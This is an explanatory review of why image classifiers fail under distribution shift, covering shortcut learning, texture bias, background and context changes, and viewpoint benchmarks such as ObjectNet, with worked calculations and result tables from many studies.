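ImageNet classifiers commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values. Scale each value to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that a new background replaces half of them with a root-mean-square change of 0.3. The L2 size of the change is

0.3 × √75,264 ≈ 82.

A common L2 limit for ImageNet is 3. The picture with the new background is about 27 times that far from the original, so the test doesn't cover it. The L-infinity test doesn't cover it either, because at least one pixel value must change by 0.3 or more, which is about 19 times the usual limit of 4/255. We could prove that no perturbation within the limit changes the classifier's answer and still not know how it would classify the picture with the new background.

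Distance alone does not explain why the classifier would get that picture wrong, because two photographs of different cows on different lawns are also far apart, and a good classifier labels both correctly. The direction of the change matters too. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that most networks tolerate a lot of random noise, yet a tiny perturbation in the right direction changes their answer. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a picture by about 39, well beyond the limit of 3. Common corruptions therefore reach distant pictures, but only in a few directions, which do not include swapping a lawn for a beach. This fits the finding of Mintun and colleagues that training on altered pictures helps most with corruptions that resemble the alterations.

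### Shortcuts

An invented example shows how a shortcut can go unnoticed. A classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In the training photographs, the animal's shape gives the right label 85% of the time, perhaps because many animals are small or partly hidden. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) gives the right label 95% of the time. Given the label, errors in the two cues are independent.

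The background and the animal's shape indicate different labels in 18.5% of the photographs. The background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of all photographs, and the reverse is true in 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25%. The background is therefore right in 77% of the disagreements, so the most accurate classifier always follows the background and gains nothing from also using the shape.

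| Test images | Accuracy using the background (%) | Accuracy using the shape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 85 |
| Corrupted, with both cues still legible | 95 | 85 |
| Backgrounds chosen at random | 50 | 85 |
| Backgrounds reversed | 5 | 85 |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would pick the background classifier, which leads by ten points. A blur that hid the animals' outlines but left the colour of the ground visible would widen that lead.

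The example depends on shape being the less reliable cue. In most real photographs, the shape alone is enough to determine the label, so a classifier that learned it wouldn't need the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use the background even then. In simplified tasks where the reliable features separate the classes perfectly, they found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

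Geometric skew concerns which solution has the smallest weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and picks a class by the score's sign. Many sets of weights may separate the training data. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and long training tends towards this solution under some conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 that separating more examples takes larger weights.

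Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, and these photographs form the majority. Separating all the photographs by shape takes large weights, whose overall size is ‖w_all‖. Separating only the few exceptions takes much smaller ones, of size ‖w_min‖. It is therefore cheaper to let the background take care of the majority and use small shape weights for the exceptions. If r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ and the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

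1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r = 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the score by at least 1.2, so an example that scored 1 drops to −0.2 or below and is misclassified. When the background barely correlates with the label, there are nearly as many exceptions as majority examples, so r is close to 1 and the upper bound keeps the weight close to zero.

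Statistical skew comes from the training process and can occur without any geometric skew. If the shape is also coded as +1 or −1 and always matches the label, while the background matches it with probability p, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But all examples count equally at the start of training, so the first step raises the shape's weight in proportion to 1 and the background's in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With p = 0.95, the background's weight starts at nine-tenths of the shape's. If the shape's weight is 1, a cow on grass scores 1.9 and a cow on sand scores 0.1, which is still correct but leaves very little margin for other errors.

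Later training steps continue to reduce the background's share, but the steps get smaller as the classifier's errors shrink. The share falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving what remains after 1,000 steps would take a total of roughly a million steps.

To check that statistical skew also affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues added an artificial cue to digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. Each picture appeared once with the cue that matched its class and once with the opposite cue. They then duplicated the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication does not change which weights separate the data, so it adds no geometric skew, but the networks trained with the duplicates depended more on the cue.

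The theorems cover linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and nobody derived the growth of the weights from anything more basic. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other kinds of failure in real networks. Their results still rule out the assumption that a classifier will ignore the background whenever the object alone would be enough to classify the image.

### Missing coverage

A classifier can also fail without any misleading cue. If every chair in the training data stood upright, training did not determine how the classifier should respond to one lying on its back. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls this a diversity shift, meaning that the test images have features that the training images lack, or the other way round. In a correlation shift, the features occur in both sets of images but go with different labels. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated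 Effect* (2022) gives the change from photographs to sketches as an example of diversity shift, and digits whose colour goes with their label as an example of correlation shift.

Both shifts can be measured. Let z be a feature that does not determine the correct label, such as the background, and let p and q be the probabilities in training and in the test. S contains the values of z that occur in only one of the two, and T contains those that occur in both. Then

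D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz,

and both lie between 0 and 1. If z takes only a few values, the integrals become sums.

In the training photographs of cows and camels, half the backgrounds are grass and half are sand, and 95% of the animals on grass are cows. In a test set with random backgrounds, that figure drops to 50%. The inner sum is then |0.95 − 0.5| + |0.05 − 0.5| = 0.9 for grass, and the same for sand, so D_cor = ½ × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45. Reversing the backgrounds in the test set doubles D_cor to 0.9. Neither case has any diversity shift, because grass and sand occur in both the training and test sets. If all the test animals stand in snow instead, D_div is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1 and D_cor is 0.

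A correlation shift in this sense can still be a covariate shift. A picture of a cow on sand has the label "cow" in both training and testing, and only the link between one part of the picture, such as the sand, and the label changes.

Real images do not come with a list of such features, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images and estimated both quantities from its internal features. Most of the datasets they examined had mainly one kind of shift. Even ImageNetV2 had a noticeable correlation shift relative to ImageNet. These estimates do not measure how hard a shift is, and they depend on what the network learned.

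Diversity shift and correlation shift seem to need different remedies. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for distribution shifts, on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. None of the 15 consistently beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift. Invariant risk minimization, which tries to keep only cues that work the same way across several training sets, scored 60.2% on coloured digits, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. On photographs of faces, it scored 85.4%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training. Researchers still use the distinction between the two shifts, for instance in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

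*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) produced both shifts from one collection of faces. Six networks learned to predict gender, with hair colour as the irrelevant feature. When they had seen only black and blond hair in training, their average accuracy fell from 97.9% on those colours to 87.8% on brown and grey. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the test changed that correlation, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks had evidently learned to rely on hair colour.

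Missing coverage is not always the milder problem. In the same study, the accuracy of five networks trained on coloured digits fell from 93.9% to 37.9% on colours they had not seen. The two problems can also be hard to tell apart. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and a few green, with no link between tint and label. A network lost at least 20% of its accuracy when all the test photographs were green. They traced the loss to a correlation, invisible to people, between the label and the difference between two colour channels, although it looks like the result of too few green photographs in the training set.

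### Texture

A cartoon of a lighthouse keeps its outline but loses its surface texture. A classifier that depends on texture should therefore fail on cartoons, even if it performs well on foggy images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence using pictures whose shape and texture conflict. They started with pictures of objects on white backgrounds and pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, and kept only those that four standard networks classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to give each object the texture of something else, producing 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin.

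People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, with no hint whether to go by shape or texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, and a substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

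Networks may depend on texture because it is enough for ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to 9-by-9-pixel patches, far too small to show the shape of most objects, included the correct label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of the validation images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 92.9%.

They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also coped better with every distortion they tried except blurring. They credited this improvement to its greater use of shape, but repainting pictures in thousands of styles is also strong data augmentation, and the variety might have helped whether or not the network came to prefer shapes.

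Later work casts doubt on the original explanation. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. They measured how often each network classified images by shape and how well it did on corruptions, renditions, sketches, norm-bounded attacks and ordinary photographs. Networks with a stronger preference for shape were less accurate on ordinary photographs, with no clear exceptions. On the other tests, adversarially trained networks often showed a different trend from the rest. None of the biases they examined, including shape preference, predicted robustness on all the tests.

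Gavrikov and Keuper also point to an earlier augmentation method that increased the preference for shape without improving robustness to corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* describes texture bias as a major explanation and cites their study as evidence against several assumptions behind it. Gavrikov and Keuper's main analysis covers one architecture and shows only correlations, so texture may still cause particular failures. The result with the elephant-skinned cat also stands, since it shows what these networks did when shape and texture conflicted. There is much weaker evidence that making a network prefer shapes will make it robust.

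### Does removing shortcuts help?

If shortcuts cause many of the failures, a classifier whose training discourages them should do better. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, and once the background gives the right answer, training does little to make it learn more. A generative classifier learns the probability of a picture given a label, so it has to model the object as well as the background. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to a picture, estimates that noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error.

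In the Waterbirds test, the background of each image usually matches the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst. The generative classifier scored 79.4% on this measure and an ordinary one scored 32.2%, both trained from scratch. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, the figures were 69.4% and 50.5%. The generative method also did best on tissue samples from a new hospital, satellite images and online comments.

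The comments provided the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. Examples where the shortcut worked soon had little influence on the ordinary classifier's training, but they continued to influence the generative classifier's. Other explanations had less support. Larger ordinary networks still did worse than generative ones on Waterbirds, and training a text classifier to model the comments without using their labels made no difference.

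This supports the shortcut account, with some reservations. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier was also more accurate on the original distribution (96.8% against 88.8%), and its results lay on the same line as those of ordinary classifiers. The largest gain therefore shows no effective robustness, although the gain on faces does. In a simulation with artificial data, the generative method lost its advantage once the reliable feature became noisy. Li, Kumar and Pathak also say that these classifiers require an impractical amount of computation to run, because the model must process each picture many times for every possible label.

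Another approach is to find the shortcut in a trained classifier and remove it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried this with only 800 training images and 200 validation images per task. In the versions shown below, an irrelevant cue matched the label in 98% of the training images and 98% of the validation images. The test sets had many more images in which the cue and label did not match. The average in the table weights each combination of label and cue equally. The last column shows this average after counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistently successful of the five correction methods they compared.

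| Task | Irrelevant cue | Validation accuracy (%) | Test average (%) | Test worst group (%) | Test average after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 | 94.5 |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 79.6 |
| Tumour in tissue or not | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 | 78.7 |
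| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 | 79.1 |

The validation accuracies show how easily a shortcut can go undetected when the validation images share it. The damage was smallest for gender, the most complex of the cues, which fits the idea that networks tend to rely on cues that are easy to learn. On three of the four tasks, the networks labelled every training image correctly, including the few in which the shortcut failed, so they had apparently memorised those exceptions.

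The successful method alters pictures in ways that change the classifier's answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has also changed, and if it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training set. In these experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert. Even with this teacher, the method didn't help on another version of the tissue task, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

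The other four methods need to know which training images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images with a tool that maps which parts of each picture influenced the classifier and groups similar maps together. It worked reliably only for the squares. For the smiling task, it put 30 pictures into one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. It never found usable groups for gender. In the tissue images, it sometimes missed the colour cast and picked out a black bar that happened to appear in a few pictures.

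Choosing between corrected classifiers was unreliable too, because each rare group had only two validation images. Measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and some methods did better with faulty group labels than with the true ones.

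## What happens when the background or surroundings change?

Classifiers usually become less accurate when an object appears against an unusual background, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the background. Researchers can measure this by cutting an object out of its photograph and pasting it onto different backgrounds. The object stays the same, so comparing two pasted backgrounds isolates their effect, but the pictures are artificial and the pasting itself can cause mistakes. Researchers can also collect real photographs of the same kind of object in different places. These are closer to the images classifiers are used on in practice, but the lighting, distance and pose tend to change along with the place.

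### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They separated objects from backgrounds using the boxes drawn by ImageNet's annotators and an algorithm that traces outlines. The resulting test, ImageNet-9, has several versions of each picture. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three ResNet-50 networks. The first was trained on about four times as many pictures as the other two, and the third was trained only on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Random guessing would give 11%.

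| Object | Background | Larger training set | Smaller training set | Smaller set, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3 | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| Unchanged | From another picture of the same class | 89.9 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Unchanged | Black | 84.1 | 63.2 | 74.9 |
| Unchanged | From a picture of a random class | 75.6 | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Unchanged | From a picture of the next class on the list | 71.2 | 48.8 | 71.1 |
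| Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8 | 42.2 | 26.7 |
| Covered with a strip of background | Unchanged | 43.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 |
| Covered with a black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0 | 32.9 | 15.3 |

Comparing same-class with random backgrounds is the most useful test, because both involve pasting the object onto a new background. The first network's accuracy is 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones, a drop of 14.3 points. The drop from untouched photographs to random backgrounds is larger, at 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those points are lost even when the new background suits the object.

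Across several architectures, the gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it. Training against norm-bounded attacks did not help, so robustness to those attacks also does not carry over to this semantic shift.

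The first network also identified the class of 43.6% of the pictures in which a strip of background covered the object. Some of this accuracy comes from the size of the covered area, which gives a hint about the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on the same pictures.

Xiao and colleagues report that the second network needed the background for about 35% of the test pictures, meaning that it classified them correctly with their original backgrounds but not with random ones. That figure is probably too high, because it includes errors caused by pasting, and because a random background usually points to a wrong class instead of being neutral.

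They then searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the network predict the background's class. One insect background caused this error for about half of the non-insect objects. The 87.5% figure depends on the number of backgrounds searched, and the network still classified about three quarters of the pictures correctly when the backgrounds were random. The search is a worst-case test, like a norm-bounded attack, but it is restricted to real backgrounds.

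### Photographs from new places

Camera traps are fixed cameras that an animal's heat or movement triggers. The background at each camera hardly varies and no photographer chooses the shot, so testing a classifier at new cameras comes close to changing only the place. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures of 15 classes of animal from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the places, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those places and on pictures from nine new places.

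The error rate was 19.1% at familiar places and 41.0% at new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced these rates to 8.1% and 19.6%. The crop removes most of the background, yet the error rate still more than doubled at new places, so the background is unlikely to be the only cause of the increase.

The cameras also differ in type, and some use infrared light while others use a white flash. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses these pictures as a test, lists other difficulties, including motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and animals very close to the lens. Beery and colleagues doubt that a different mix of species explains the result, because the overall mix was similar at the familiar and new places. Their test realistically measures what happens when somebody installs a new camera, but it can't separate the effect of the background from everything else that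 changes, and its averages may hide different results for some subsets of pictures.

Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, looked at context in everyday photographs. They started with Visual Genome, a collection in which annotators had listed the objects in each picture, and sorted the pictures of each class by what else was in them, such as "cat with sink" or "dog with surfboard". This gave 12,868 sets across 410 classes. For two sets X and Y of the same class, they computed the overlap

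overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|),

which is the number of shared pictures divided by the size of the smaller set. They linked sets that overlap and used the resulting network of links to calculate a distance between any two sets, including pairs with no pictures in common.

In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs. The training pictures of cats always included sofas and beds, and the test pictures always showed dogs with shelves. Only the training pictures of dogs changed.

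| Training pictures of dogs | Distance from dogs with shelves | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4 |
| With bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5 |
| With benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7 |
| With boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0 |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the last row, the classifier labeled 76% of the dogs as cats, presumably because the only animals it had seen indoors were cats. Accuracy fell about as much when the classifier had to tell cups from bowls (from 88.8% to 27.6% on cups), but less on the other two tasks. When it had to tell horses from elephants, accuracy on horses fell from 96.4% to 72.9% over a similar range of distances. A dog on a surfboard probably also differs from a dog by a shelf in pose, size and lighting, so the distance doesn't measure background alone.

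### Backgrounds that go with a label

Pasting also lets researchers decide how often each label and background occur together. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto oceans and lakes or onto forests. In the training set of this test, Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the link between a background a and a label y as P(a | y) / P(a). Water is behind 95% of the waterbirds but 26% of all the birds, so the ratio is about 3.7.

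A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 97.3% accuracy, with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) gives the accuracy for each of the four groups in a single run on the same data.

| Group | Training pictures | Ordinary training (%) | Rebalanced with known groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8 | 89.7 |
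| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3 | 85.8 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6 | 91.9 |

The average accuracy for ordinary training is 97.0% when each group is weighted by its number of training pictures. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of those pictures, so the 43% error rate in that group barely lowers the average.

The network in Sagawa and colleagues' study labelled every training picture correctly, including the waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorised the exceptions. Kumar used this memorisation to find the exceptions without knowing the groups. Blurring the training pictures changed the network's prediction for about 70% of the birds on the unusual background, but for only 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. Using these changes to rebalance the training set raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved when the groups were known. Blur, a common corruption,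 helped to reveal a shortcut here, but only on one dataset.

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to produce pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In one version, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds on dirt and in jungles, and labradors and corgis in snow and on beaches. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 83.8% after the swap. In another version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear in deserts and on mountains, and labradors and corgis on dirt and in jungles. The link between breed and background is just as strong, but accuracy after the swap was 53.1%. On pictures with the training backgrounds, accuracy was 98% to 99% in every version. Lynch and colleagues tried six training methods on the version they call hardest, and none reached 70%.

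A remedy that works on one of these tests may fail on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best of 22 training methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another collection of objects in varied contexts. They proposed three conditions for a useful benchmark: ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods get different scores, and methods rank in a similar order on other benchmarks where the shortcut causes similar difficulty. Waterbirds did best on the last condition, and MetaShift was weaker. ImageNet-9 failed all three, so it is a poor way to compare remedies, although it can still measure how much a classifier depends on backgrounds.

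### The hardest pairing

Accuracy can thus depend on which background goes with which object, even when the rest of the test stays the same. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) tested whether the object-background combinations that are hard for some classifiers are also hard for others. Li ranked 40 ImageNet classifiers from different architecture families by their ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li then paired adjacent classifiers in the ranking and randomly assigned one of each pair to a selection half and the other to an evaluation half.

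The pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines of the objects. Li chose eight objects and eight backgrounds, cut out 100 examples of each object, and pasted every example onto all eight kinds of background at a fixed size. A classifier had to pick one of the eight object labels, so guessing would give 12.5%. For an object f and a background b, the background effect is

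e(f, b) = average over the selection half of [accuracy on f against b − accuracy on f against flat grey].

A pairing gives each object a different background. Li checked all 8! = 40,320 pairings for the one with the lowest sum of effects, then tested the evaluation half on this hardest pairing and on 200 random ones. Every pairing uses the same objects and backgrounds equally often, so only the combinations differ.

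Pasting could still affect the answers, so Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings. Li left a classifier out of the main analysis if this changed its number of correct answers by more than 8 out of 800. The check only limits the net change, since new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. A network could also use the shape of the pasted edge as a shortcut, so *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) slightly blurred the edges of its pasted objects. When Li did something similar, the result hardly changed.

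On the photographs used to choose the pairing, mean accuracy in the evaluation half was 49.8% on random pairings and 42.4% on the hardest one. But the worst of 40,320 pairings will look bad partly by chance. After allowing for the search, the lower bound on the loss was only 1.3 points, below the 3 points Li had set as the smallest loss that would count. The better evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs, on which 14 of the 20 evaluation classifiers passed the pasting check. Their mean accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one, a loss of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. A third set of photographs gave a similar loss.

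The table splits the loss on the new photographs by object. The last column gives the share of COCO photographs of each object that also contain the background.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Loss (points) | Share of COCO photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 | 37 |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 | 2 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 | 19 |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 | 5 |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 | 3 |
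| Dog | Sky | 1.3 | 18 |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 | 60 |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 | 16 |

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for about 70% of the total. When Li removed both objects and both backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, but the lower bound of 0.6 was too low to meet the study's standard. The result is therefore good evidence that a few combinations are hard for many classifiers, but weaker evidence of a general effect.

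The exhaustive search may not have been necessary. Taking the random pairing on which the selection half did worst gave a loss of 5.3 points on the new photographs, which is not distinguishable in these data from the loss on the hardest pairing.

The hardest pairing also added little information about which classifiers are better. On the new photographs, one classifier was reliably ahead of another in 79 of the 91 comparisons. None of these leads met Li's criterion for a reversal, which required the leader to fall behind by more than 2 points even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range, though a few pairs changed order in the raw scores. Classifiers that were weaker on ImageNet generally lost the most. These results come from pasted pictures, so they don't show whether the same combinations are hard in real photographs, the source of difficult backgrounds in collections such as CounterAnimal.

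### Is the background legitimate evidence?

A classifier can be right to use the background. Cows are more common on grass than on beaches, and people use context too, especially when an object is blurred or far away. Xiao and colleagues accept this, as do Lynch and colleagues, who consider a background cue harmful only when it is enough to trigger a label in the object's absence.

The background should influence the answer more when the object is unclear. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, a sandy background favours "camel" by 19 to 1, and the background and the animal's appearance are independent given the label. If the appearance favours "cow" by 1,000 to 1, "cow" still leads by 1,000 / 19, or about 53 to 1. If the picture is blurred and the appearance favours "cow" by only 5 to 1, "camel" leads by almost 4 to 1 and is the better answer. Sensible use of the background can therefore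 explain mistakes on unclear objects, but not on a plainly visible cow.

Xiao and colleagues infer that their networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because most objects in ImageNet are easy for a person to recognise. Li's results for airplanes also suggest this. In the selection half, airplanes lost only 4 to 6 points on sky and clouds compared with flat grey, but 27 to 51 points on each of the other six backgrounds. Rarity is not a good explanation for the worst of these losses, since more than a third of COCO's airplane photographs contain a building, though perhaps not directly behind the airplane.

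If the classifiers made good use of context, a suitable background should also help. In Li's study, no background reliably raised accuracy by more than one point over grey. However, flat grey resembles an overcast sky, so it may not be a neutral comparison for airplanes.

Training a classifier to ignore the background may make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. In the ImageNet-9 table, training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5% but lowered it on untouched photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Much of that drop may come from training on pasted pictures, because the two networks were only 2.5 points apart on pasted pictures with same-class backgrounds. Whether even a small loss is acceptable depends on where the classifier will be used. Familiar scenery can help a classifier whose camera stays in one place, but it won't help at a new site.

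## What happens when the viewpoint, pose or lighting changes?

Odd viewpoints and poses caused some of the largest failures in older image classifiers. The best recent models have recovered most of the lost accuracy on photographs of household objects. But most models that researchers have tested against people still do worse than people when an object is turned far from its usual position. Harsh lighting and camera settings can also make classifiers wrong most of the time.

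### ObjectNet

People tend to photograph things from the front and the right way up. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduces a large collection of 3D models, gives the example of a television, which few people would photograph from the floor behind it.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph objects at home. Each worker chose an object they owned, and an app picked one of four rooms to put it in, one of 50 rotations, and one of three camera angles (from above, from the side, or at 45 degrees). To show the rotation, the app animated a box turning into the required position, with its faces labelled to match the object, such as the front and top of a chair. It used a box because a picture of the object might have steered workers towards typical examples. The box stayed on the phone's screen as a guide, and workers could match the rotation to within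 about 20 degrees.

Workers sent in 95,824 photographs for ObjectNet, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. Many of the rejected photographs were of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the photographs.

ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% right on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap hardly narrowed.

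Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to changes in room, rotation and camera angle. They report a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even when the setting has no effect. Each shared class has about 41 photographs per room. If a network had a 29% chance of classifying each photograph correctly, regardless of room, its best and worst rooms for a class would still differ by about 15 points on average. The best and worst of the three camera angles would differ by about 10. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence about any single factor, although the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance.

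### The dispute over cropping and labels

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the test mixed up two tasks. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several, so a classifier might recognise the labelled object and still name another one. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and ran six networks on the cropped pictures.

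Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in Borji's own tests. But Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than the original scores, and compared with the original scores, cropping gained only 10 to 15 points. Some classes gained much more, such as bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Borji estimates that even if cropping could add 30 points to the published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

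Clearing up which object to name explains only part of the recovered accuracy. A crop also removes most of the room and enlarges the object, so some of the gain may reflect the networks' trouble with unfamiliar surroundings or small objects. Someone using a classifier in practice may have no box to crop to.

Borji also found, but did not count, mislabeled pictures, objects that a person could identify only by reading the packaging, and easily confused pairs of classes, such as "bath towel" and "bed sheet". These cases probably explain only a small part of the original drop, because later models' predictions match ObjectNet's labels on 88% of the pictures in the shared classes.

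### Scores since 2025

That 88% comes from Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*. They trained a family of models at Meta on 5.4 billion captioned web images and then 22 million videos. The models classify an image by comparing it with the written class names. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of them and of SigLIP2, Google's competing model.

| Model | Size of image network (billion parameters) | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
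|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 58.3 |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| SigLIP2, largest | 1.1 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |

The largest Perception Encoder scores higher on the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet than on ImageNet itself. The 40-point gap of 2019 is gone, although the higher score doesn't mean ObjectNet is easier, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes to confuse. Going from the smallest model to the largest raises accuracy by 16 points on the shared ObjectNet classes, but by only 7 on ImageNet.

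Newer models do not always do better on ObjectNet. *TuringViT* (2026), from the carmaker Xpeng, reports a higher average score than SigLIP2 across six classification tests with a tenth as much training data, but its larger model scored lower than a SigLIP2 model on ObjectNet.

Barbu and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ObjectNet at about 95%, based on seven people. Borji notes that they asked these people which objects were in a scene, which is a different task from giving the one label that counts as correct. The remaining gap between models and people is therefore uncertain.

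### Rendered objects in rare poses

Software can show objects in poses that would be hard to set up in real life, such as a bus turned upside down. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found around roads, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Six numbers describe each pose, three for rotation and three for position.

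They first checked that the rendering was not the problem. On 36 ordinary views of each object, Inception-v3, a network from Google, was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet. When they then chose all six numbers that set the pose at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object. It did much better on ball-shaped objects, which look similar from every side, so rotation must be an important part of the difficulty.

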